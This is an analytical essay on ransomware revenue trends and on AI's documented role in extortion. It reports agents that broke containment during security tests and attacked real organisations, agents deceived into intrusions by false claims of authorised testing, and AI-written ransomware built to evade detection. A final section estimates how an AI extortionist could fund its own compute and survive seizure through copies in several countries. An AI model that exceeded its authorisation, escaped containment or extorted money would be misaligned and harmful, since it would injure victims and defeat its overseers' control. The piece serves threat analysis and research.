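Chainalysis later raised its 2024 total to $892 million. That would make both falls smaller, but the first half would still be down by at least 14%. So payments had probably begun to fall within months of the takedowns, and the fall deepened after July.

A few very large payments explain much of the difference between the two halves. Dark Angels received $75 million and ALPHV received $22 million from the owner of Change Healthcare, both in the first half. Without them, the drop from the first half to the second would be about 19% instead of 35%. This comparison overstates their importance a little, because the second half may have had large payments that never became public.

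FinCEN's American reports also suggest that the biggest payments disappeared. The average amount per incident fell by 32% in 2024, from about $728,000 to $497,000, but the median payment fell by only 11%. A decline spread evenly over all victims would have lowered both by about the same proportion. The number of incidents fell by 2%, and nearly all of them involved a payment or an attempted one, so almost as many American victims paid as before.

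This counts against crediting the 2024 fall mainly to refusal, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 35% as Victims Resist Demands* (2025) did. Refusal could still have mattered in two ways. If attacks on American companies grew, more frequent refusal would have kept the number of payers from growing with them. A victim who is able to refuse also gets a better price, and *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* found that the gap between ransoms demanded and ransoms paid widened, reaching 53% in the second half of 2024.

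The loss of large groups is a plausible reason for the missing payments. Lizzie Cookson of Coveware told Chainalysis that no group had quickly absorbed the market share of LockBit and ALPHV, although this had happened after earlier takedowns. Many newcomers attacked small and medium-sized companies and demanded smaller ransoms. Of the ten groups that earned the most in the first half of 2024, only Akira became more active in the second. If the takedowns had only moved money to other groups, more of those groups should have become more active.

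That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because a list of the highest earners in any half-year will include groups that were lucky. Dark Angels, for example, was very unlikely to collect another record ransom six months later. The list also leaves out groups that were small early in the year and grew later, as RansomHub did.

A delayed loss of trust fits the timing less well. The payment rate among Coveware's clients averaged 32% in the first half of 2024 and 28.5% in the second, a relative fall of about 11%. The rate was still 32% in the third quarter, so distrust may have contributed to the fourth-quarter drop but cannot explain much of a slowdown that began in July.

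Coveware's payment rate had also been falling for years before police broke into either group. It went from 76% in 2019 to 41% in 2022, then averaged about 30% in 2024 and 24% in 2025. The rate fell by roughly 19% a year up to 2022, 14% a year over the next two years and 21% in 2025. No sudden change in 2024 suggests that the takedowns started or greatly accelerated the decline. But the payment rate also fell through 2023, when revenue roughly doubled, so it cannot explain the sharp swings in revenue either.

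### Two ways to split the change in 2025

In 2025, claimed victims rose by 50% and revenue fell by 8%. A source for the payment rate is enough to work out what happened to the mean payment:

change in m = change in R ÷ (change in N × change in p)

Each change is a ratio of the new value to the old. The ratio is 0.92 for revenue, which fell from $892 million to $820 million, and 1.5 for claimed victims. The result depends on whose payment rates one uses. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* gives Chainalysis's rate for 2024 as 62.8%, a point lower than the figure in Computing, but this difference barely affects the result.

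| | With Chainalysis's rates | With Coveware's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Payment rate | 62.8% to 28% | about 30% to 24% |
| Number of victims who paid | down 33% | up 19% |
| Mean payment | up 37% | down 23% |
| Mean payment, if revenue reaches $899m | up 51% | down 15% |

Chainalysis's payment rates imply that fewer victims paid and that the average payment rose, while Coveware's imply the reverse. Because the number of victims rose by half, the payment rate had to fall by more than a third for fewer victims to pay. Chainalysis's rate fell by 55% and Coveware's by 21%.

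Neither calculation is sound. The Coveware column multiplies the number of names on leak sites by the payment rate among one firm's clients, who are a different set of victims. If gangs padded their lists and attacks actually rose by only 26%, Coveware's rates imply that the number of victims who paid did not rise.

The Chainalysis column has the advantage of drawing on payments the company can see directly, but it is less complete for recent years than for older ones. Chainalysis revised its 2024 payment rate from less than half in the first report to 62.8% a year later, an increase of at least a quarter. If the 2025 rate rises by the same proportion, it will reach at least 35%, and the fall in the number of payers will shrink from 33% to 16% or less.

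A higher mean payment, like a higher median, would not show that attackers had found richer victims. If a third of payments disappeared and all of them were tiny, the mean would rise by about half even though nobody paid more. With the 8% fall in revenue, it would rise by about 37%, the same as in the first column.

Whichever rates one uses, the share of victims who paid fell, probably by at least a fifth, and the extra attacks did not bring in extra money. Both findings fit the view that victims are refusing to pay. But the figures cannot show whether more or fewer victims paid in total, or whether attackers collected larger ransoms, so they cannot show whether the loss of skilled groups was still holding down the mean payment in 2025, as the police explanation would predict.

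### Encryption against theft alone

If victims refuse because a promise of deletion is worth little, those who face only that promise should pay least. In the second quarter of 2026, 15% of Coveware's clients paid in cases of data theft alone, compared with 19% of all its clients. Encryption or other disruption occurred in 42% of its cases that quarter, according to Veeam. If the remaining cases all paid at the 15% rate, the payment rate in disruptive cases was

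(19% − 0.58 × 15%) ÷ 0.42 ≈ 25%

This gap is clear, and wider than the four points found for late 2025. It is only an estimate, since attackers in some of the remaining cases may not have stolen anything either.

The same figures can be used to estimate how much a change in the crime lowers the payment rate when victims' attitudes stay the same. In the first quarter of 2026, attackers had disrupted systems in 58% of cases. If 25% of those victims and 15% of the others had paid, the overall rate that quarter would have been between 20% and 21%, but it was 23%. The shift away from encryption therefore explains about 1.5 points of the four-point fall between the quarters. The rest came from lower payment rates within each kind of case, or from chance.

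Sophos's surveys of organisations with encrypted data show a steady payment rate, which is harder to reconcile with growing refusal to pay. Sophos (2025) also reported that 53% of companies that paid had negotiated the ransom below the first demand. Victims who still pay but bargain successfully may therefore account for some of the pressure on revenue.

### Large victims against small ones

Attackers who moved from large companies to small ones would collect smaller ransoms. In the Dutch police cases, Meurs and colleagues found that companies with more yearly revenue paid larger ransoms, but revenue had no clear effect on whether they paid. Their model's coefficient implies that a company with ten times the revenue paid about 48% more, while the elasticity they give in the text implies about 32% more.

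Even on the higher estimate, attackers would have had to switch to victims a tenth as large for the average ransom to fall by a third, roughly the fall in FinCEN's reports. The newcomers' choice of smaller companies, which Cookson describes, is therefore probably only part of the reason for the fall in 2024. But the estimate may understate the effect of size, because the model holds insurance and data theft constant, and both may be more common among large victims.

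Smaller companies may also be less able to refuse to pay. Sophos found that organisations with 100 to 250 employees were falling further behind larger ones at stopping attacks before encryption. If better defences are the main reason victims refuse, attackers who turn to small companies should find more victims who need a decryption key, though they would have to charge less for it. Coveware's rates do not separate large clients from small ones, so they cannot be used to check this.

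### Insured victims against uninsured ones

In the Dutch cases where insurance status was known, insured victims made up a fifth of the total but paid 70% of the money, about €23.4 million out of €33.3 million. Pressure from insurers could therefore reduce criminals' revenue a great deal even if most victims were uninsured.

The model linked insurance only to the amount paid, not to how often companies paid. Computer Weekly confused the two when it reported that insured companies pay 2.7 times more frequently. Insurance may not even cause the larger ransoms, because companies with more to lose are more likely to buy a policy.

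The timing of the fall in Dutch payments is also consistent with an effect from insurers' tighter terms, which began in early 2021. After allowing for insurance, backups, theft and company size, victims who paid in 2022 paid an estimated 70% or so less than those who paid in 2021. The estimate is imprecise, and the war in Ukraine and the fear of breaking sanctions, which came in the same year, may also have reduced payments. A better test would compare the fall among insured victims with the fall among uninsured ones, but the paper does not break down each year's payments by insurance status.

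### Places with and without bans

Payment bans offer the cleanest comparison in principle, because a law applies on one side of a border from a known date. StateScoop called the bans in North Carolina and Florida untested tools soon after they passed, and there is still no good measurement of their effect. A researcher would compare the change in attacks on public bodies in a state with a ban to the change in similar states without one:

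effect = (after − before, with a ban) − (after − before, without a ban)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected all the states, such as a takedown or a new software flaw. But small numbers make the result unreliable. If public bodies in one state suffered 20 attacks in a typical year and a ban prevented a fifth of them, the count would fall to 16. The count would often change by four or five through chance alone, so detecting the ban's effect would require data from many years or many states.

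### Causes that reinforce one another

The causes also overlap. Insurers required backups, which allowed victims to refuse to pay. The police operation that revealed LockBit had not deleted victims' files also gave governments evidence for sanctions against its leader.

Under the payment rule, it can be impossible to divide the credit for a refused ransom between two causes. The company in the original example would pay $0.7 million, including legal costs, to prevent $0.8 million of harm. If distrust of the attackers lowers the harm prevented by $60,000, the company still pays, since $0.7 million is less than $0.74 million. If a possible sanctions penalty instead raises the cost of paying by $60,000, it still pays, since $0.76 million is less than $0.8 million. If both happen, paying costs $0.76 million and prevents only $0.74 million of harm, so the company refuses. Police, who revealed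 that data had not been deleted, and governments, which imposed the sanctions, could each claim to have prevented the whole ransom.

Causes can also offset each other. Takedowns that scatter affiliates among many small groups may raise the number of attacks, while weaker ransomware and smaller demands lower the income from each attack. Someone who looked only at attack numbers would then conclude that the police had failed, when ransoms alone would point to the opposite conclusion.

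### Data that would settle the dispute

The most useful record would cover every victim in one population, including those who refused to pay. It would list the demand, the payment, the type of attack, the state of the backups and any insurance. Researchers could then measure N, p and m for the same victims and compare companies that differed in only one respect.

Australia has come closest to this, but its law requires businesses to report only payments. The Department of Home Affairs (2024) had considered making them report demands as well. iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups* (2026) gives the first figures. Businesses reported 94 payments in the eight months to January 2026, 19 from operators of critical infrastructure and 75 from other businesses with a turnover above A$3 million. Without the number of businesses that refused, nobody can calculate a payment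 rate. It would be 50% if 188 businesses had faced a demand, but only 10% if 940 had.

The figures also leave out the amounts paid, which the law keeps confidential, and smaller companies, which it exempts. According to The Record's *Australian ransomware victims now must tell the government if they pay up*, the law covers only the top 6.5% of businesses, though these make up about half the economy. The department also expects reports to increase as businesses learn about the duty, so a rise in the next few years would not prove that more of them were paying. The direction of any bias is hard to judge. In a Veeam survey reported in FBC News' *More Australian firms are panicking and paying ransoms* (2026), more than half of Australian businesses said they had paid, but that share cannot be checked against the 94 official reports.

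Researchers can estimate the missing number of victims by matching names across separate lists. Meurs et al. (2025) propose linking police reports, incident responders' cases and leak sites, each of which captures different victims. The idea works like counting fish by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. In the earlier Dutch data, 34 of the 55 Dutch victims known to an incident-response firm had also gone to the police. If 62% of all victims report, the 418 successful attacks on organisations in the police files would imply about

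418 × 55 ÷ 34 ≈ 676

attacks in total. The true number would be higher if clients of such firms are more likely than other victims to call the police.

Measuring the effect of police operations requires data on attackers' income. The University of Twente's summary of Tom Meurs's doctoral research reports that nearly half of ransomware groups stopped operating after police interventions, and that no type of intervention was clearly better than the others. But a group's closure is a poor measure of lost income. Cisco Talos found that LockBit fell from first in its 2024 ranking to 35th in 2025, while Akira and Play benefited from taking in affiliates of defunct groups. Chainalysis says it can track attackers who work for several brands by how they launder money. If it published what the same affiliates earned before and after a takedown, outsiders could estimate how much income those affiliates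 recovered elsewhere, which is the unknown k in the earlier calculation of police effects.

Britain could provide a better test of bans than the American states, because its planned ban covers public bodies and critical infrastructure but leaves other companies in the same country free to pay. Its planned reporting duty covers medium and large organisations in both groups. The comparison would be useful only if the reporting duty started well before the ban, perhaps a year or more, because otherwise there would be no reliable figures on how often each group suffered attacks and paid before the ban.

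## What AI systems have done in extortion so far

The payment records do not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not, so the evidence on AI in extortion comes from individual cases. By early December 2026, security firms and AI companies had described about half a dozen. A person started the operation in each case, and no payment is known to have been made in any of them. Most involve AI agents, which are language models connected to other software so they can carry out long tasks step by step.

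### The campaign run with Claude in 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its AI programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data and extort the owners. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data but did not encrypt it. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin and were occasionally higher.

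The criminal gave Claude standing instructions, which falsely claimed that the work was authorised security testing. Claude then did much of the work inside the victims' networks and helped to decide which data to take. It also did work that Conti had employed whole departments to do. It read stolen financial records to judge how much each victim could pay, and wrote ransom notes that cited the victim's finances and the regulations it might have broken. For some victims it drew up "profit plans" that compared extorting the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing individuals named in the files.

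Anthropic concludes that one person with an AI agent can have the impact of an entire criminal team. It is a good source on who did what because it could examine how the criminal had used Claude, although the documents it published are simulations of the originals. It does not report whether any victims paid. The demands were in line with the payments Coveware's clients made at the time, but few victims paid anything when their data was stolen but not encrypted.

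Anthropic banned the accounts and began building tools to detect similar activity. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) also describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. Any money the seller made came from other criminals, so it would not appear in any count of ransoms.

### The prototype known as PromptLock

An account ban works only against criminals who depend on a company's service. Researchers at New York University showed in the same month that a simpler form of the attack could run without such a service. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes their prototype, which the public first heard of as PromptLock. A control program uses a language model to carry out each stage of an attack, from examining the victim's files to writing the ransom note. The code can differ from one attack to the next, so security software that looks for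 known ransomware may miss it.

The researchers tested the prototype in several kinds of computing environment, using modest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models found most of what they were meant to find, their code usually worked, and their ransom notes were credible and specific to the victim. But the prototype left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack. It did not spread to other machines, maintain lasting access or make serious efforts to avoid detection. The tests therefore showed that a model could handle extortion on a machine it had already reached, which is much easier than taking over a company's network.

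### How autonomous JadePuffer was

Less than a year later, an agent did some of what the prototype had left out. The security firm Sysdig observed an attacker in late June 2026 and named it JadePuffer. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), the original report published on 1 July, described "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end by a large language model". The agent entered one server, searched it for passwords and other valuable data, and then attacked a second server, the real target. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted databases and left a ransom note.

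The evidence that a model was doing this work is strong. When a login failed, the agent found the cause and applied a working fix 31 seconds later, much faster than a person could have written it. It issued more than 600 separate pieces of code in a short time, many with comments explaining why it had chosen a target or a step. People rarely write such comments in code they will use once, but language models do by default.

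This evidence concerns the work on the two servers. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark said that a person had chosen the victim, set up the operation and supplied the servers behind it. The agent also had a password for the victim's database that Sysdig never saw it steal. CyberScoop takes this as a sign that a person had obtained the password earlier, while Clark's report treats its origin as unknown. The claim that AI ran the whole attack is too strong, because the agent did an affiliate's technical work for a person who made the business decisions.

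The operator looked distinctly unskilled to Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel, according to the firm's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026). His best evidence is that the agent created a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it or sent it anywhere. Nobody could have sold the victim a working key, so a victim who knew that the key was lost had no reason to pay. The agent's code also mentioned a backup copy of the deleted data, but Sysdig found no evidence of one.

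Even a victim who paid might have sent the money to someone other than the attacker. Expel says there was no bitcoin address, but the note that Sysdig published contains one that programming manuals commonly use as an example. Clark could not tell whether the model had reproduced the address from its training data or the operator controlled it. The address had received about 46 bitcoin over its history, but this is not evidence that the victim paid, since anyone who copied the example from a manual could have sent coins there.

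It is also unclear how much of the attack affected a real organisation. Clark mentions that the agent read and acted on text that somebody had planted for it. This, together with Sysdig's detailed record of the agent's commands, suggests that the first server was a decoy set up by researchers, though Clark does not say so. He describes the second server as a working system belonging to a victim that Sysdig has not named.

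JadePuffer returned to the first server in July. In *JADEPUFFER evolves*, Clark (2026) identified the attacker by its unchanged contact address. The new ransomware was a purpose-built program that targeted the files of trained AI models. The attacker also corrected its worst commercial mistake by storing the encryption key in a form it could later unlock. Sysdig estimates that rebuilding one specialised model would cost a company $75,000 to $500,000. Sysdig sells protection for such systems, so it has some interest in a high figure.

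The operator could now charge victims to recover their files, but only those without good backups had a reason to pay. Sysdig saw no data theft in the second attack and found no leak site or payment page, so a company that could restore its own files risked nothing more by refusing. If the first server was a decoy, the July attack could not have earned anything.

### Gangs that share the work with agents

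Established ransomware gangs have used agents more cautiously. Sophos recovered files from late August 2026 that show how a group called Aur0ra worked, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026). Its members gave agents a way into a victim's network and a goal, and the agents explored the network and tried to gain control of it with little further direction. People carried out the initial break-in and launched the ransomware themselves. Three of the victims whose networks the agents had largely taken over later appeared on Aur0ra's leak site, which suggests they had not paid by then.

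Aur0ra's members told the agents that the intrusions were authorised tests, much the same story as in the 2025 campaign. At first they relied almost entirely on Anthropic's models, but later added models from xAI, Moonshot and the programming tool Cursor. Sophos thinks they may have done so because they had moved from building tools to attacking victims. Using several suppliers also means that a gang loses less when one of them closes its accounts.

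In September an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware service attacked a group of British schools and encrypted 37 machines. The security firm Bitdefender infers from the timing of the attacker's commands that a person chose the tasks and an AI model handled the retries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate*. After a failed command, the next attempt usually came within 40 to 101 seconds, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten everything, while moving to a new task took minutes. Bitdefender had no record of the attacker's instructions to an AI. Its inference is plausible, although a person with prepared scripts might sometimes produce a similar pattern.

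Hackers have also used AI in ransom negotiations. In November Israel National News (2026) relayed a Channel 12 report about Russian-speaking hackers who had stolen about half a million files from a large Israeli company. They had an AI agent study the company's finances, and it estimated that the company could afford about $500,000. The company replied that its experts put the cost of such attacks at $60,000 to $80,000, or 12% to 16% of the demand. The agent interpreted this as willingness to negotiate and advised the hackers to present the ransom as insurance against a leak rather than as a fine. The report drew on work by the firm Gambit Security and does not mention any payment.

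The table shows how people and AI divided the work. A dash means that the published accounts do not settle the matter.

| Case | Chose victims | Worked inside the network | Encrypted files | Set the price or wrote the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude campaign, 2025 | Person and AI | Mostly AI | Nobody | AI |
| JadePuffer, June 2026 | Person | AI | AI | AI |
| Aur0ra, August 2026 | People | Mostly AI | People | – |
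| 3AM, September 2026 | – | Person and probably AI | – | – |
| Israeli company, November 2026 | – | – | – | AI |

Choosing victims is the only task that no attacker is known to have left entirely to AI, probably because it takes a person little time and greatly affects how much the attacker earns.

### AI's share in the rise of attacks

Clark had seen no other victims of JadePuffer when he spoke to CyberScoop, so that attacker can explain almost none of the 78% rise in claimed victims in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Some observers nonetheless connect AI with the rise. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) describes a report by the security company NCC Group that discusses JadePuffer alongside growing ransomware activity.

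ZeroFox makes a better argument. It says that the number of ransomware attacks has long depended on how many people have the skill to carry one out, from the first search to the ransom demand, and that a rented or stolen AI model can now supply that skill. If this is right, agents should allow many more criminals to attack. The falling price of access would also matter more, because a beginner could buy access cheaply and leave the rest to an agent.

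The group most often linked to this idea is N0n, which appeared in September 2026. TechRadar's *Mastercard and Visa data leaked in breach* reports that N0n threatened Visa and JPMorgan Chase in November and, when they did not pay, published marketing data taken from outside suppliers. National Law Review's *Ransomware Group n0n Claims it Hit Financial Industry with AI Agents* reports that independent AI agents carry out the group's attacks and that the group recorded 365 victims in three months. TechRadar cites more modest evidence from SOCRadar, whose researchers found signs that N0n used AI coding agents to build and maintain its tools, which does not show that the agents attacked victims.

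The number of victims is also doubtful. *Hackers Leak User Data From JPMorgan, Visa, and Mastercard* (Wilkins, 2026) gives ZeroFox's estimate of two attacks a day, or roughly 180 in three months. The group cannot have made all 365 claims in the third quarter, because it began only in September and was still claiming many victims in November. Even if it had, and all the claims were genuine, they would account for less than a third of that quarter's increase of 1,238.

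Attacks also grew about this fast in 2023, by CTIIC's count, two years before the campaign with Claude, so a surge in 2026 could have happened without a new cause. The security firms' forecasts also suggest that agents are not yet behind most attacks. Bitdefender expects attacks like the one on the British schools to become more common in 2027, and Sophos thinks other gangs are highly likely to adopt agents.

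The known cases are almost certainly an undercount. Gambit Security and another firm, CloudSEK, could study Aur0ra because the group had apparently left a folder of its files open on the internet. A more careful gang would leave investigators with little evidence besides timing, as in the 3AM case. AI can also help with work that leaves no trace in a victim's network, such as building the control panel that the administrator of The Gentlemen says he built in three days. AI has probably made some gangs faster and helped some new ones start, but there is no good evidence that it caused most of the rise in 2026.

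### Agents that attacked without permission

In all of these cases, the AI worked for criminals, whereas an AI actor would seek money for itself. The closest events to this so far happened in 2026 during the AI companies' own security tests, when agents broke into real organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test that was supposed to keep the agents isolated from each other. METR, an organisation that studies what AI systems can do, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test scored the agents' work.

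Later that month, Anthropic disclosed three similar failures in which its models had escaped containment and targeted other organisations, according to ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dated the earliest intrusion to April and attributed the intrusions to wrongly configured tests.

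Neither company's incidents are known to have included a demand for money. Hugging Face held data that an extortionist could have threatened to publish, but the agents seemed interested in their score instead. The incidents are therefore good evidence that agents can enter real organisations without permission, but not that they would try to profit from it. In the JadePuffer case, an agent did write a ransom note, but it did so for a person who had chosen the victim. No public case involves both an unauthorised attack and an AI system's own attempt to collect a ransom.

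## Whether the same ceiling would limit an AI that extorts money

Nobody has publicly reported an AI system collecting a ransom for itself, so any estimate of what one could earn has to start from what human gangs earn. The same ceiling might apply, because victims decide how much to pay and an AI attacker would face the same victims. But the ceiling could also be higher for an AI, because some limits on human gangs, such as the shortage of skilled attackers and the risk of arrest, might not apply to software.

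A ceiling on the whole trade would not stop a newcomer from taking income away from others. The Gentlemen made about 10% of all claims in early 2026, less than a year after the group appeared, and 10% of $900 million would be $90 million a year. Suppose that total revenue R really is fixed, and that an AI carries out n attacks while everyone else carries out N, with equal success. The AI would then earn

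R × n ÷ (N + n)

If an AI attacked as often as all human criminals combined, it would get half of the total ransomware revenue, or $450 million, and the criminals would lose the same amount. However many attacks it carried out, it could never earn more than the total of $900 million.

If total revenue is fixed, a further attack adds nothing to it. If it is not, each further attack adds, on average, the payment rate times the mean payment. The truth is probably between the two. Victims don't know how many other organisations are under attack, so there is no obvious reason for them to be less willing to pay in a busier year. But attackers may already have hit the most profitable targets, leaving poorer or better-prepared ones for further attacks.

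### Why the ceiling might hold

Cheaper labour is the most obvious advantage that AI offers an attacker, but figures from 2025 suggest that it adds little revenue. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the number of victims rose by half in 2025, the most active year on record, while payments stayed somewhat below their 2020 and 2021 levels. The Record cites researchers at the security company Ontinue who found a wider gap, with attacks up 132% and payments down 35%. The 35% figure matches Chainalysis's first estimate of the fall in payments in 2024, so it may not be independent evidence.

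Lower costs mainly make it worthwhile to attack targets that rarely pay. If AI cut the cost of the attack in the earlier example from $5,000 to $500, the attacker would need only one $250,000 payment in every 500 attacks to break even, instead of one in every 50. But at that rate, 10,000 attacks would bring in only $5 million. Check Point Research counted fewer than 10,000 claims in total in the first nine months of 2026.

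The fall in revenue in 2024 better supports the view that AI could raise ransomware revenue, because it came mainly from smaller payments per incident after police had broken into ALPHV and LockBit. If revenue fell because fewer attackers could extract very large ransoms, an AI with that skill could add much more revenue than one that only made attacks cheaper. A return to the 2023 peak would bring attackers about $350 million more a year.

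An AI's promise to delete stolen data would be no easier to check than a gang's. It might be harder to trust if the AI ran as many copies, because the promise would have to hold for every copy and a victim could not tell whether one had kept the files. An AI that expected to operate for many years would have more reason to keep its word than a gang that planned to close soon, because it would have more future profit to lose. But that is true only if victims can recognise the same attacker later. An AI that used a new name for each campaign would have no more reputation to protect than a new gang.

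Distrust reduces payments but does not end them. In the second quarter of 2026, two years after LockBit's broken promises became public, 15% of Coveware's clients in theft-only cases still paid. Distrust also matters much less when a victim needs a decryption key.

The other argument for a firm ceiling is that a known AI extortionist would frighten victims and governments into refusing to pay. Something similar happened to Conti in 2022, when many victims stopped paying for fear of breaking sanctions. A company might find it just as hard to justify paying an AI that nobody controlled, especially if its insurer refused to reimburse the payment.

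Conti's victims knew whom they were dealing with, though, and its members were soon collecting ransoms under other names. An AI actor's victims might think a person was behind the demand. Investigators of the attack on British schools could only infer the use of AI from the timing of commands. New bans would also take time, as Britain's has. A hostile public reaction could reduce an AI's income once investigators had identified the AI, but probably not during its first campaigns.

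### Why it might loosen

LockBit's affiliates typically kept 80% of each ransom, and its developer received the other 20%. An AI that could do the affiliates' work would keep the whole ransom, less its costs. Before those costs, that is five times the developer's share. This would make extortion much more profitable for the AI but would not change what victims pay.

An AI that worked without affiliates would also avoid a weakness that police exploited in the LockBit operation. It would have no partners who could be scared away or cheat it. It would still need computers to run on, ways to spend its cryptocurrency and perhaps brokers to sell it access, and any of these could fail or expose it.

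Immunity from arrest would matter less than it might seem, because many human extortionists already have something close to it. By May 2024 the United States had charged six members of LockBit, according to the Justice Department, but only two were in custody, one of them in Canada awaiting extradition. Khoroshev, the alleged leader, was not in custody. OCCRP's *US Charges LockBit Ransomware Mastermind, Offers $10M Reward* quotes the American government's complaint that Russia "continues to offer safe harbor for cybercriminals". Payments to LockBit still fell by 79% in the second half of 2024. To the extent that police caused the fall, they did so by seizing servers and exposing the group's secrets.

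An AI could be more exposed to such seizures than a person is. Khoroshev lost his servers and was back online within days. An AI can act only where its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are stored and running, so a seizure that would only interrupt a human criminal's business could end an AI that had no other copy. An AI with copies in several countries would be much harder to stop, just as spare servers make a gang harder to stop.

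An AI could also negotiate with many victims at once, but a lack of negotiators does not seem to be what limits gangs' revenue. Few of Clop's MOVEit victims paid, and more than half of the victims in the leaked LockBit chats never wrote to the attackers, so an AI would have had little chance to negotiate with them.

Small companies might be different, because their ransoms may be too low to justify a human negotiator's time. Most of the ransoms in the LockBit leak were between $2,000 and $40,000. To collect $100 million in ransoms of $10,000, an AI would need 10,000 victims to pay. If a fifth of victims paid, it would have to attack 50,000, about seven times the number of claims in the first nine months of 2026. Such a campaign would be very hard to keep quiet.

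Better judgement about what each victim would pay could raise income without more attacks. Three versions of the company in the earlier table might have break-even ransoms of $0.7 million, $0.4 million and $0.1 million. An attacker who had to ask all three for the same amount would do best at $0.4 million, which two would pay, for a total of $0.8 million. One who knew each company's limit could collect almost $1.2 million, or 50% more. If the whole trade earned 50% more, its revenue would be about $1.35 billion, only slightly above the 2023 record.

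The real gain would probably be smaller, since human gangs already read their victims' accounts and insurance policies and bargain over the price. Victims bargain too, as the Israeli company did, and professional negotiators help them hide how much they could pay. What a company can afford is also a poor guide to what it will pay, because a rich company with good backups may have little reason to pay anything.

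Human attackers have already caused enormous harm and often earned little from it, which weakens the remaining argument, that an AI might make graver threats than a gang would dare to. MGM Resorts put its losses from a 2023 attack at more than $100 million, according to ASIS International, but paid no ransom. Change Healthcare's owner did pay, but Dark Angels, which often avoids disrupting its victims' operations, received more than three times as much from one company.

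Under the payment rule, a more serious threat raises what a victim will pay only if the victim believes that the attacker will not carry it out once paid. A victim may not believe this of someone prepared to do terrible damage. A serious threat also brings in the police and the government, which have reasons to refuse payment beyond that victim's losses.

### What ransoms would buy in computing

An AI actor would most obviously use money to rent the chips it runs on, which are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). One of these is the H100, an older Nvidia chip that many companies still use. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, completed H100 rentals from neoclouds, which are cloud companies that specialise in GPUs, averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74 an hour, renting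 one H100 for a year costs about $24,000.

The newer B300 costs far more. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* put it at $7.19 an hour in late November, or about $63,000 a year.

According to the Justice Department, LockBit took in at least $500 million from September 2019 to May 2024, an average of about $107 million a year. The table shows how many GPU rentals this and other yearly incomes would pay for year-round. The last column compares each income with the roughly $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results.

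| Income | Per year | H100s | B300s | Share of $725bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole ransomware trade | $900m | 37,500 | 14,300 | 0.12% |
| LockBit, including affiliates | $107m | 4,500 | 1,700 | 0.015% |
| LockBit's developer alone | $21m | 890 | 340 | 0.003% |
| LockBit's owner from the 2025 lite panel | $1.3m | 53 | 20 | 0.0002% |

The last row extrapolates a full year's income from just over four months, and nearly 90% of the income in those months came from one victim. None of the rows subtracts the cost of attacks or of laundering the money. At the advertised H100 price, the whole trade's income would rent about 29,000 chips instead of 37,500.

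The first row may also be too low, because Chainalysis misses some payments. But even if the true world total were twice $900 million, it would be only a quarter of 1% of what the four companies planned to invest.

An AI that extorted money only to keep itself running would need very little of this revenue. A server with eight H100s costs about $192,000 a year to rent. The Gentlemen appear to have closed one negotiation at $190,000, which would have paid for such a server for almost a year.

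Many copies could share that server if they ran an efficient model. Ornn, a company that sells data on computing prices, estimates in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that open-weight models, which anyone can download, cost $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens (the fragments of words that a model produces) on rented hardware. A copy that wrote 50 tokens a second without pause would produce about 1.6 billion a year, at a cost of roughly $190 to $550. A single $190,000 ransom could pay for more than 300 copies for a year. These prices are for hardware that is always fully busy, so one copy on its own would cost far more. A more capable AI might also cost more to run than these open-weight models.

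Competing with an AI laboratory would take much more money. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot has discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300. At the November price, 8,000 B300s would cost about $504 million a year, or 56% of the world's ransom payments. Moonshot wanted them only to serve its users. Tencent's deal with Oracle covers 100,000 GPUs. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that Elon Musk said SpaceX had secured $40 billion in debt to buy GPUs and expand its data centers. That is more than 40 years of the world's ransom payments at the current rate.

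An AI that took in as much as LockBit did at its peak could run many copies of itself, but it couldn't train models on the scale of the leading laboratories. The ceiling would therefore mostly limit training, since even a small share of today's ransom income would pay for running many copies.

Money may not always buy computing power, either. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s, which customers rent without a long contract, as sold out from February to April 2026. Its price index hardly moved in February and March, so it didn't reflect the shortage. Customers who signed contracts could still get chips, but a long contract for thousands of GPUs requires an identity that the provider will accept.

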